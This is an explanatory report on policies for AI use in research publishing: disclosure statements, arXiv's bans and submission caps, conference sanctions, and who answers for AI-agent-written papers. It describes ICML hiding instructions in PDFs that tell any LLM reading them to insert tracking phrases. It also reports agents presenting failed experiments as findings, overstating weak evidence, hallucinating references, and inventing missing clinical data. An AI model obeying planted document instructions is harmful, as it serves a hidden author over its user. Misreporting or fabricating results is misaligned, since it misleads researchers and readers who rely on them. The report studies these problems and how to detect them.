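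Authors mostly disclosed the uses that respondents cared least about. Editing appeared in 96.5% of disclosure statements at ICLR and 81.4% at EMNLP, while synthetic data appeared in only 2.1% and 2.5%. Some of this gap must exist because far more people use AI for editing than for generating data, but authors may also find editing easier to admit.

Most respondents (71%) expected authors to take responsibility for the AI's work, but 77% of ICLR's statements and 98% of EMNLP's did not include this. The omission is less serious because authors are responsible for the paper whether or not they say so. An explanation of how they checked the AI's output is more useful to readers, and 62% of respondents wanted one.

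The same AI-use statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the papers shared no authors, and a detector flagged the text as AI-generated. It was a good statement by the researchers' criteria. Its authors took responsibility, described how AI helped with wording, and said it played no part in the ideas or analysis. Some of the 95 teams may have used AI in exactly this way, but a reader can't tell which.

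### Why authors stay silent

Many authors don't know what they are supposed to report. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) is by Avi Staiman, who owns an author-services company and has trained over 30,000 researchers in responsible AI use. He points out that most guidelines don't make clear whether authors must report searching with Google Scholar Labs, which uses AI, or using AI to help phrase a discussion section. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026) reports that editors of these journals also find it unclear when and how to disclose AI use.

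Authors may also regard AI use as too ordinary to mention. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use if he could have done the task himself. Others may not realise they are using AI, because companies have built it into email and word processors. Respondents to a survey of 777 researchers, cited by Mohapatra and Pruthi, gave similar reasons for not disclosing, including that they had judged the use appropriate themselves.

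Staiman thinks researchers fail to disclose AI use mainly because they fear that an editor or reviewer will hold it against the paper. His company receives a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts. Gray found hints of similar concealment in the published literature. After researchers publicised some of the words that ChatGPT overuses in spring 2024, authors suddenly used several of them less, while lesser-known signs of AI use kept becoming more common. Some of those authors may have decided that the words were bad style. But in a 2025 Springer Nature survey, which Gray also cites, researchers admitted that they had not disclosed about half of their LLM use. Among early-career researchers and PhD students, the undisclosed share was more than three quarters.

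Disclosure has another drawback for people who write in a second language. An author who reports using AI for translation reveals to reviewers that English is probably not their first language. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help until the review is over.

Bans discourage disclosure most directly, because an author or reviewer who discloses a forbidden use admits to breaking the rules. Perlis and colleagues suggest this is one reason so few reviewers at the JAMA Network disclosed using AI.

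### How readers judge disclosed AI use

The fear is partly justified. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people and organisations who disclosed AI use lost trust, mainly because their work seemed less legitimate. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites another experiment in which a line disclosing AI help slightly lowered people's ratings of a news article.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, got a different result with scientific abstracts. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT and had an LLM edit each one and write another from the full paper. They asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts of all three kinds. About half were told how each abstract was written. The rest had to guess, and their guesses were no better than chance. Readers who were told rated every kind higher. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust rose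 from 0.28 to 0.83 for LLM-edited abstracts, but only from 0.51 to 0.54 for LLM-written ones.

Akpinar and colleagues' experiment suggests that disclosure can settle readers' suspicions. But asking participants to guess about AI use may have made them suspicious, and the experiment had no group that read the abstracts without thinking about AI. All the participants had used LLMs, and they were reading abstracts rather than deciding which papers to accept.

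*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested how disclosure statements affect ratings, though only with AI reviewers. The researchers took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, changed only the disclosure statement, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions. None gave a significantly lower rating when authors disclosed AI help with writing, code or research than when they reported using no AI.

Three of the six AI reviewers gave lower ratings when the authors disclosed that an AI research agent had planned and run the experiments and that they had reviewed each step. When each of these three chose papers alone in a simulation, the statement led it to reject an extra 8 to 18 percentage points of the papers it had accepted. All six gave lower ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work, but that was the only statement of AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility. The researchers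 know of no study that has tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

If human reviewers react the same way, authors who used AI only for polishing can disclose it safely, but authors who let an agent run their experiments, the group readers most need to know about, have a reason to understate its role. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* suggests not showing AI reviewers the disclosure statement. Editors could also withhold it from human reviewers until they have given a first score, then release it so they know what to check more closely.

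### What should authors have to disclose?

Gray wants authors to disclose every use of AI that affected the final text, including copyediting, and to say so explicitly if they used none. Journals already treat conflicts of interest this way. A missing statement then stands out, and Gray expects that many people who would omit a disclosure would not write a false one. If nearly everyone has some AI help, though, nearly every paper will disclose it, and readers may stop looking at the statements.

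Others would limit disclosure to substantial use. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would require it when AI directly affects the results or generates or analyses content, data or images. Authors then don't have to report trivial uses, but they have to decide for themselves what is substantial. The researcher who doesn't report tasks he could have done himself already applies such a rule.

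Mohapatra and Pruthi use their survey scores to propose when AI use should be disclosed. Disclosure would be mandatory for generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses; recommended for 13 tasks, including writing code; and optional for editing and formatting. The scores are a questionable basis for these categories because the respondents chose to take part and disagreed widely. Writing code scored only 2.96, but a mistake in analysis code can reverse a result.

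ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to the 2027 conference, uses a similar list and an almost identical template but requires more disclosure. Authors must report AI help with 12 kinds of task, including proofs, interpreting results, translation and implementing methods. The policy only recommends reporting the use of AI to "create or edit software code", but implementing a method usually means writing code, so authors could choose whichever description suits them.

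The longer list may still have made the statements more informative. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* sorted 159 statements from ICLR 2027 submissions by the most substantial use they reported. Of these, 98 reported more than help with the text, and 24 described an AI doing research work largely on its own. None said the team had used no AI. A year earlier, only 16.1% of ICLR's statements mentioned code. Researchers were also using AI for more tasks by the 2027 round, so the new rule can't be the only cause of the change.

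*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) also favours disclosure by task, and argues that it can't be voluntary. The argument draws on the economics of markets where buyers can't judge quality. If readers can't tell who used AI, only the authors who admit it are disadvantaged, and others learn not to disclose.

The best option seems to be a required checklist on which authors answer yes or no to whether they used AI for each task that could change the findings, but not copyediting. Respondents in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey wanted more disclosure when people supervised the AI loosely, so for each "yes" authors should add a sentence on who checked the work and how.

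### A vague statement and a checkable one

Suppose a team has used an LLM to help analyse a health survey. It could write:

> Generative AI tools assisted with the preparation of this paper. The authors reviewed the output and take responsibility for it.

This would satisfy many journals. But "preparation" could mean correcting commas or running the whole analysis, and "reviewed" could mean a quick read. A more useful statement might be:

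> In October 2026 we used Claude Opus 5.5 to write the code that merges the three survey files and runs the main regression. R.M. wrote a second version without AI and got the same estimates. Both versions, the prompts and the session logs are in the public repository with the data. We also used the model to shorten the discussion. We did not use AI to generate or fill in data, choose references or interpret results.

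A reader could run both versions of the code and compare them, or check the logs for instructions the authors didn't mention. If the results turned out to be wrong, an editor would know to start with R.M.

The last sentence is hard to check, because nobody can see a chat that the authors left out of the repository. It is still worth including, because if someone later finds that a model filled in missing values, the authors will have made a specific false statement, which is harder to excuse than an omission.

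### Honest and dishonest authors

A specific disclosure also protects honest authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if a detector flags a paper, authors can refer to an account they gave before anyone accused them. Having to state what they checked can also prompt authors to check something they would otherwise have skipped.

Disclosure rules do very little about authors who are willing to lie. An editor can compare the disclosure statement with the paper, and a non-existent reference would contradict a claim to have checked every reference. But most AI use leaves no such trace, and finding it would take the AI tool's logs or a colleague who speaks up. Someone who buys a paper from a mill already makes a false claim of authorship to the journal, and is unlikely to hesitate to lie about using AI.

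## Bans and submission limits at preprint servers and conferences

Journals and conferences can rarely prove that a disclosure statement is false. Some venues no longer rely on these statements and instead penalise authors for unchecked AI output or limit how many papers each person can submit. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, now does both. Its volunteer moderators check only that a submission is proper research and in the right category, which is far less thorough than peer review.

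Most of arXiv's new rules are meant to protect moderators' time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, reports that monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

### Reviews and first-time authors

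arXiv began with the papers that are easiest to generate. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers (which argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's reason, which was that LLMs had made papers fast and easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results". According to The Decoder, arXiv said the rule wasn't technically new, because it had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in at their discretion.

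arXiv published no figures to support this rule, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tried to supply some. They had a language model sort arXiv papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else, then estimated how many in each group an LLM had written, mainly from titles and abstracts. One method counted adjectives that LLMs overuse, and the other was a commercial detector, Pangram. For computer science they found:

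| Method | Year | Reviews and position papers written by LLMs | Other papers written by LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjectives | 2023 | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Adjectives | 2025 | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram | 2023 | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Pangram | 2025 | 43.3% | 23.3% |

arXiv was right that LLMs wrote a larger share of the reviews. But computer scientists post far more papers of other kinds, so the LLM-written papers outside the review category were almost six times as numerous. On that estimate, keeping out every review would remove only about one LLM-written paper in seven.

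The estimates are rough. The adjective method marked 13.1% of reviews from 2020–2022 as LLM-written, when hardly any could have been, and the researchers had to correct for this. Neither method measures quality, and arXiv's complaint was about papers that waste moderators' time. A review may well take longer to judge than an ordinary paper because it reports no new results for a moderator to assess.

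The rule affects some subjects much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2% of the papers in the Computers and Society category as reviews or position papers, compared with 2.4% in computer vision. Researchers who write about AI policy may therefore need a journal's approval before posting about half of the papers they could previously post without it.

Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Previously, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough to start posting. In Jones (2026), the astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, says that AI generates a large fraction of fraudulent submissions. He describes the rule as mostly a way to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from "sending some rubbish to arXiv".

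An endorsement is a check on the person submitting, and it is hardest on honest newcomers who don't know anyone established in their field. It also does nothing about authors who already post on arXiv.

The social science preprint server SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, though it still considered some empirical studies of AI in society case by case. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy on AI.

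### The one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who don't check LLM output. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, wrote that if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of this, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples, reported by 404 Media, were hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model, such as an offer to change a summary or a note telling authors to replace a table's made-up data with their real numbers.

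arXiv finds suspect papers with software, and readers can report papers that it has already posted. A moderator then documents the problem, and the chair of the section has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, according to Dietterich's comments to 404 Media, reposted by techyes. Authors can appeal.

The ban lasts a year. After that, according to the announcement, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept each paper before the author can post it on arXiv. Dietterich gave no end date for this condition, so a first offence seemed to end an author's normal use of arXiv permanently. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). He said that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in "a number of cases" and typically lifts it after three accepted papers.

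The difference matters because Dietterich announced the policy in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, as Tay points out. An author who read only that thread would have expected a much heavier penalty than the one Sigurðsson describes.

### Punishing without proof of intent

arXiv doesn't have to find out what an author knew or intended. Its code of conduct holds that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", as Research Information reports. The offence is failing to check, and the manuscript itself can prove that. If a table still has a model's note asking for the real numbers, it makes no difference whether the authors were dishonest, rushed or new to chatbots.

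A US university could not find someone guilty of misconduct on that basis, because it would have to show at least that the person knew of a risk and was indifferent to it. arXiv can reasonably require less proof because its penalties are lighter. It makes no official finding of misconduct, and a banned author keeps their job and can still submit to journals.

The evidence isn't always as incontrovertible as the policy implies. A leftover comment from a model is near-conclusive evidence of LLM use. A fake reference is weaker evidence, because an author who never used an LLM may have copied it from Google Scholar, which is careless but breaks a different rule. An appeal should succeed if the author can show where the reference came from, and moderators should look for several fake references or some other sign of AI use before imposing a ban.

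Penalties that don't consider intent mainly harm co-authors. Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot to fill gaps in a reference list the night before a deadline, and it invents two papers. arXiv typically holds all the authors jointly responsible, so it could also ban the student's supervisor and a statistician who ran one analysis. In computer science, where people read and cite preprints long before a conference publishes them, a one-year arXiv ban could seriously harm a postdoc looking for a job.

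Prolific authors face the largest risk. If each paper has a 1% chance of containing an unchecked reference that a colleague added, someone who co-writes 15 papers a year has a 14% chance each year of having at least one such paper. Reading every reference list before submission would remove most of that risk, and arXiv wants to encourage this habit. Dietterich's examples are all faults that any co-author could have seen in the manuscript.

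arXiv does make exceptions. Joint responsibility applies only if everyone listed agreed to be an author, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, and arXiv would generally refer someone who added a name without permission to their institution. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration and may suspend that person. The harder case is a co-author who agreed to be listed and approved a draft, but never saw the references added afterwards. Under the code that person is responsible, and would have to rely on the appeal.

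### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Anna Abalkina, who studies corruption in academia, welcomes the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. But in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who led the study of organised fraud in *PNAS*, doubts that arXiv can apply it at scale. Thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references probably reach arXiv each year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Richardson argues that if arXiv pursues only some cases to save time, authors will have little reason to start checking their references.

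Enforcing the penalty would take a lot of work. arXiv now receives submissions at a rate of roughly 480,000 a year. If 1% of them contained a hallucinated reference, that would make 4,800 cases a year, or more than 90 a week, and each would need a moderator's report and a section chair's decision. Volunteers would do much of this work, and arXiv introduced the penalty partly to reduce their workload.

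Software could find many of the cases that moderators used to miss, but someone would still have to confirm each flag. arXiv doesn't seem to have published how many authors it has suspended since May, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk of a ban is large enough to change anyone's behaviour.

In a comment quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurðsson points out that outsiders don't see the submissions arXiv rejects, some of them "really really egregious". Sigurðsson gives a more modest purpose for the extra consequences, describing them largely as a way to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying again and again. A ban can do that without catching most offenders, because it blocks further submissions from those who are caught.

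Nature quotes Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that uses AI to help with peer review, as saying that banned researchers will simply take their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't justify posting their work on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together. Valeri Kremnev, co-founder of an AI company, supported the ban but asked why arXiv had singled out AI hallucinations when there was so much other slop.

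Dietterich told Nature that authors who don't check such simple things may well have left others unchecked too. A fake reference is therefore a good reason to distrust a paper. But a paper with clean references may still be untrustworthy, because an author can run the list through a checker in minutes and leave an invented measurement in the results. This rule would not penalize that author. Sigurðsson expects arXiv's detection tools to be useful only for a short time, as AI improves and authors adapt to each new measure.

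### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter, careful or not, to two new submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. Moderators could already limit individual authors who sent far more than others. Boboris says that before AI there was an easily recognisable limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what is reasonable now and improves its moderation tools.

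The limit of three active papers matters mainly when moderation is slow. Someone with two October papers still on hold could submit one more in November, but couldn't submit a second that month until moderators had dealt with one of the three.

Dietterich, now chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, says "a relatively small proportion of authors" submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other papers by days or weeks. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv also complained about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI.

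Early figures show submissions still rising despite the cap, but more slowly than their recent average. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Most of the increase came from October's extra day. The daily average rose about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360, while submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years.

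That slowdown isn't evidence that the cap works either. Monthly totals vary with conference deadlines and the academic calendar, and nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received in October without the cap. Even a cap that worked as intended might barely change the total. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 submitters had been sending five papers a month and the others one each, limiting those 20 to two each would cut submissions by less than 6%, which about two months of normal growth would offset.

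arXiv could learn more from other numbers, such as how many people who used to send three or more papers a month now send two, how long papers wait, and what share moderators reject. The number of support tickets per paper would also help, because the cap is meant to save moderators' time, and they may save a lot of it if the missing papers were the worst ones.

The cap is also easy to get around, because arXiv counts only the papers a person submits, not those they co-wrote. On the blog telescoper (2026), an astrophysicist expects large collaborations to have different members submit. According to Avasthi (2026), arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. Avasthi, who wants scientists to share more unfinished work, points out that a paper mill can rotate submitters just as easily. The January rule should make this somewhat harder for mills, since each new submitter needs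 an endorsement, but a mill that sells author slots has many customers, and some will have posted on arXiv before.

A student posting thesis chapters or a mathematician working alone has nobody to take turns submitting with. Avasthi also objects that rejected papers count toward the limit, so if a moderator wrongly rejects a paper, its author loses half of that month's submissions. A paper withdrawn before arXiv announces it doesn't count, which gives authors a reason to withdraw doubtful papers early.

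More broadly, Avasthi complains that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should deal with them, and that it should use AI to check submissions, for example by recalculating statistics from the posted data. Papers linked to their data, code and version histories could go through quickly while others wait. ScienceAlert likewise reports the view that more AI may be the answer to AI slop.

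Avasthi is right that the cap is crude, but most people with three good papers ready at once would lose fairly little by waiting a few weeks. Checking the evidence behind each paper would sort them better, but arXiv would first have to build and test a system for doing so, and theoretical papers have no data to check. The cap is reasonable as a temporary measure, provided that arXiv reports its effects. Avasthi notes that arXiv has set no criteria for lifting it.

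### Conferences punish reviewers too

Because many reviewers at machine-learning conferences also have papers under review there, the conferences can punish bad reviewing by rejecting those papers, a sanction that arXiv lacks. In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because an author of each had been a "highly irresponsible" reviewer. Some of these reviewers had abandoned their reviews, and others had submitted very poor ones, including some generated by LLMs.

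ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, did this on a much larger scale in March 2026. Some of its reviewers could use an LLM in limited ways, and the rest had agreed not to use one. The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs they gave reviewers, telling any LLM that read the file to include two phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. They caught 506 reviewers using an LLM after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers by those reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

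This evidence is stronger than a detector's score, and the reviewers can't claim they didn't know the rule. The method caught only people who gave the whole PDF to a model and pasted in the answer, so the true number of rule-breakers was probably higher. But the penalty is much less fair to co-authors than arXiv's, because they could have checked their own paper's reference list, whereas they couldn't see a colleague's confidential review of someone else's work. They do lose less than they would under a year's ban, since they can send the paper to the next conference a few months later.

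Conferences have been less consistent about hallucinated references. ICLR's rules for its 2026 meeting let it reject papers for unchecked LLM output, and reject a reviewer's own papers if the reviewer submitted an LLM-written review containing false claims. NeurIPS was more lenient when the detection company GPTZero reported in January 2026 that about 50 papers accepted the year before contained more than 100 hallucinated references. The organisers responded that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. By May 2026, arXiv could ban an author for a year for leaving a hallucinated reference in a preprint.

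### Limits on applications and author lists

Funders face a similar surge in grant applications. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It gave AI as a reason and reported that some investigators had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. The limit affects only the few researchers who submit more than six a year, and arXiv's limit probably also affects few people.

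The agency counts an application against every principal investigator it names, so a team can't get around the limit by changing who submits it. CVPR similarly limits each person to 25 papers, including those they only co-wrote.

arXiv would close its own loophole if it counted papers the same way, but a limit of two per author would make large collaborations impossible to run. A particle physics experiment with thousands of members, all of whom sign its papers, could post two papers a month, and none of those members could then post anything else.

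## When an AI system did most of the work: who answers

Bans and submission limits apply to the person who submits a paper. That is fair if the submitter did the research or could at least have checked it. But AI research agents now produce some papers, and the submitter may only have chosen a topic and picked the best result.

### What the people did

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners tested whether a paper produced by an AI system could pass peer review. Their system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, drafts the paper and reviews it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. One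 of the three scored above the average needed for acceptance, and the other two did not.

People gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers by checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and implemented it, and that the formatting was right. They changed nothing in the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that the same papers would have existed without this filtering, at greater cost. But anyone judging the system's reliability would also want to know about the discarded outputs, which no reviewer saw. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If every paper had that chance, at least one of any three would get in 97% of the time.

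The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all its submissions, because it didn't want to set a precedent before scientists had clear standards for disclosing such work. So nobody had to answer for the successful paper after publication.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system as first author and allowed people as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three LLM reviewers scored 253 complete submissions, human experts read the top 79, and the organisers accepted 48. Authors had to state how much of the work AI did in each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers, or about seven of them. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes the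 agent system used for one of the accepted papers, counts only five of the 48 as fully AI-generated. Both counts probably depend on what authors chose to report.

The organisers' software looked up the references in all 253 submissions and flagged at least one reference in 142 of them. Some flags were probably wrong, but authors themselves complained that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related". The papers' human co-authors knew that an AI system had led the work, yet many apparently submitted the reference list without checking it.

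Readers also learn little from an accepted paper about the attempts that came before it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a group of agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments, and the fourth produced a paper that Agents4Science accepted.

Some researchers let an agent do much of the work but remain responsible for the paper's methods and claims. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes one such paper, which people verified and edited before submitting it to the ALIFE 2026 conference, where it was accepted. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) presents five papers for which people supplied general instructions and a sentence or two about the research area. All five list "Autonomous Research Agents" as the author. The team published the agents'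 plans, event records, reviews and code, so readers can check much of the work, but anyone with a question would have to write to the people who built the system, who are not listed as authors.

### Weak papers and overstated ones

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a stricter test than peer review. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

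People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did the rest of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented the failures as findings. An AI reviewer they consulted repeatedly never recommended acceptance, and they mostly responded by adding caveats.

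Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce every result. The test covered two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. A repeat of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

When the Agents4Science organisers asked human authors about the limits of the models they had used, some reported the more troubling fault that the models produced stronger claims than weak evidence could support. Bianchi and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

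Anyone who signs such a paper has to check for both faults. An expert could see what was wrong with the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test by reading them. To catch an overstated result, the signer may have to compare the text with the experiments' output. That takes longer, and a co-author who sees only the manuscript can't do it.

### A proof that needs no trust in its author

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work by using Lean, a program that checks proofs. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and results already proved. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the steps. A reader still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one the paper claims, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

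Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) used this kind of check in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could be substantially faster, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithm refutes the assumption by taking about *n*^1.9992 steps, though for a list of a million numbers that would save only about 1%, ignoring constant factors.

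An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model found the algorithm instead, with no human input during the session. In September 2026 Anthropic shared it with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT under a confidentiality agreement, and offered to pay them. The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm, extended it to further problems, and replaced part of the argument with known results. After the paper was finished, another run of an internal model verified the main results in Lean.

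The paper credits Claude with discovering the algorithm but does not list it as an author, and the two humans "take full responsibility". They are well placed to do so because they had tried similar approaches without success and can explain every step. But they say they contributed as individuals and not as part of their university duties, so if someone had alleged misconduct, it would have been less clear than usual who should investigate. The paper doesn't name the Anthropic employee who ran the session.

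### Correct and still disputed

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid that starts smoothly and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked together, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When a smaller group solved a related problem, staff moved agents over from other prize problems. They later passed useful ideas between groups.

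According to Quanta Magazine, the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced results on closely related equations twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. He had obtained them with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the approach from their work and rushed to pursue it, and whether their private Codex material had played a part. Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because of his employer.

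OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two prize problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before the two released it, and recognises that the pair were first to solve one of the related problems.

A Lean check doesn't help with any of this, and comparing the methods doesn't settle it. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, while Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) traces OpenAI's strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Buckmaster and Alpöge also built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas. Two teams that start from the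 same published papers can arrive at similar proofs without copying.

OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement that it is "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months to have influenced the system. Both could be true, because the first statement covers a longer period and more products. But only OpenAI holds the training records, and nobody in this dispute could demand its files. A university investigating a professor for plagiarism could demand the professor's.

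The paper's author is a company, OpenAI, which conflicts with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Under the declaration, responsibility for correctness and for citing earlier work stays "exclusively with the human authors", and authors who can't trace where an idea came from should say so in the paper. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that it is an attempt to preserve the culture of mathematics unchanged, and that mathematicians should develop new ways to credit people and evaluate machine-made results. A company can withdraw a faulty paper, as OpenAI did with its three preprints, but its name on a paper doesn't show who decided which work to cite.

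### Who could have known

In the cases so far, at least four parties might answer for a paper. In the earlier example, an AI system fails to load a file of clinical data, invents values to replace it and reports a clear result.

| Candidate | What they could have known | How they could have prevented it | Sanctions that reach them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person who submits | Whether anyone had checked the analysis | By not submitting until someone had | Retraction, bans, a misconduct finding if they knew of a risk |
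| Person who ran the system | Whatever the logs show, including abandoned runs | By checking the data that the system loaded | The same, if they are an author or work for an institution with misconduct rules |
| Developer | How often its model invents data | By making the model stop and report the missing file | Lost customers, and retraction if it is the author |
| Publisher | What the manuscript and any deposited files show | By rerunning the analysis | Deindexing |
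| Nobody | – | – | None, though an editor can still retract the paper |

For most purposes, the person who submits the work is the best choice to answer for it. They decide that it is ready for others to rely on, can easily hold it back, and are already subject to sanctions. But they may have honestly missed a problem. A supervisor who submits a student's paper, for example, can ask how the student checked the analysis but can't watch every run.

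The person who ran the system can also know how many attempts preceded the published one. Suppose someone has an agent test ten factors that have no real effect on a disease and writes up only a significant result. At the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will produce such a result. The paper would accurately describe the test it reports, but neither a co-author nor a publisher could see the other nine. The penalty should therefore fall on the person who ran the tests, and journals should insist on knowing who that was.

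A developer usually can't see what is wrong with a particular study, but it can know how its model tends to fail, which individual users have no good way to measure. Holding it responsible for every false result would be unfair, since users may ignore warnings or instruct the model to make data up. But when a company's own staff run the model and announce the result, the company is in the position of an author. Research funders have little power over the company unless it takes their money.

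Publishers can rerun code and look up references, and they earn money from the paper, so it is reasonable to expect them to do these checks. Deindexing is too blunt a way to enforce this.

If Lean has checked a result, there is a respectable case for holding nobody responsible for it, because the theorem is true whether or not anyone signs it. But someone still has to make sure the paper cites the right people and explains the proof in a form others can use. A clinical finding always needs a signer, because a reader who doubts it needs someone who can produce the patients' records.

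### Ghostwriters and paper mills

People have long signed work they didn't do, including the customers of paper mills. An editor can expose many of these customers by asking for the original data or the reason for choosing a method. The same questions work on someone who submits an AI agent's paper without understanding it.

The comparison with paper mills fails when it comes to blame. A mill's customer lies by signing the paper, whereas someone who uses an AI system may have disclosed it and may have a complete record of what it did. A mill also has owners whom a government could prosecute, even if few governments do, but nobody can punish an AI model.

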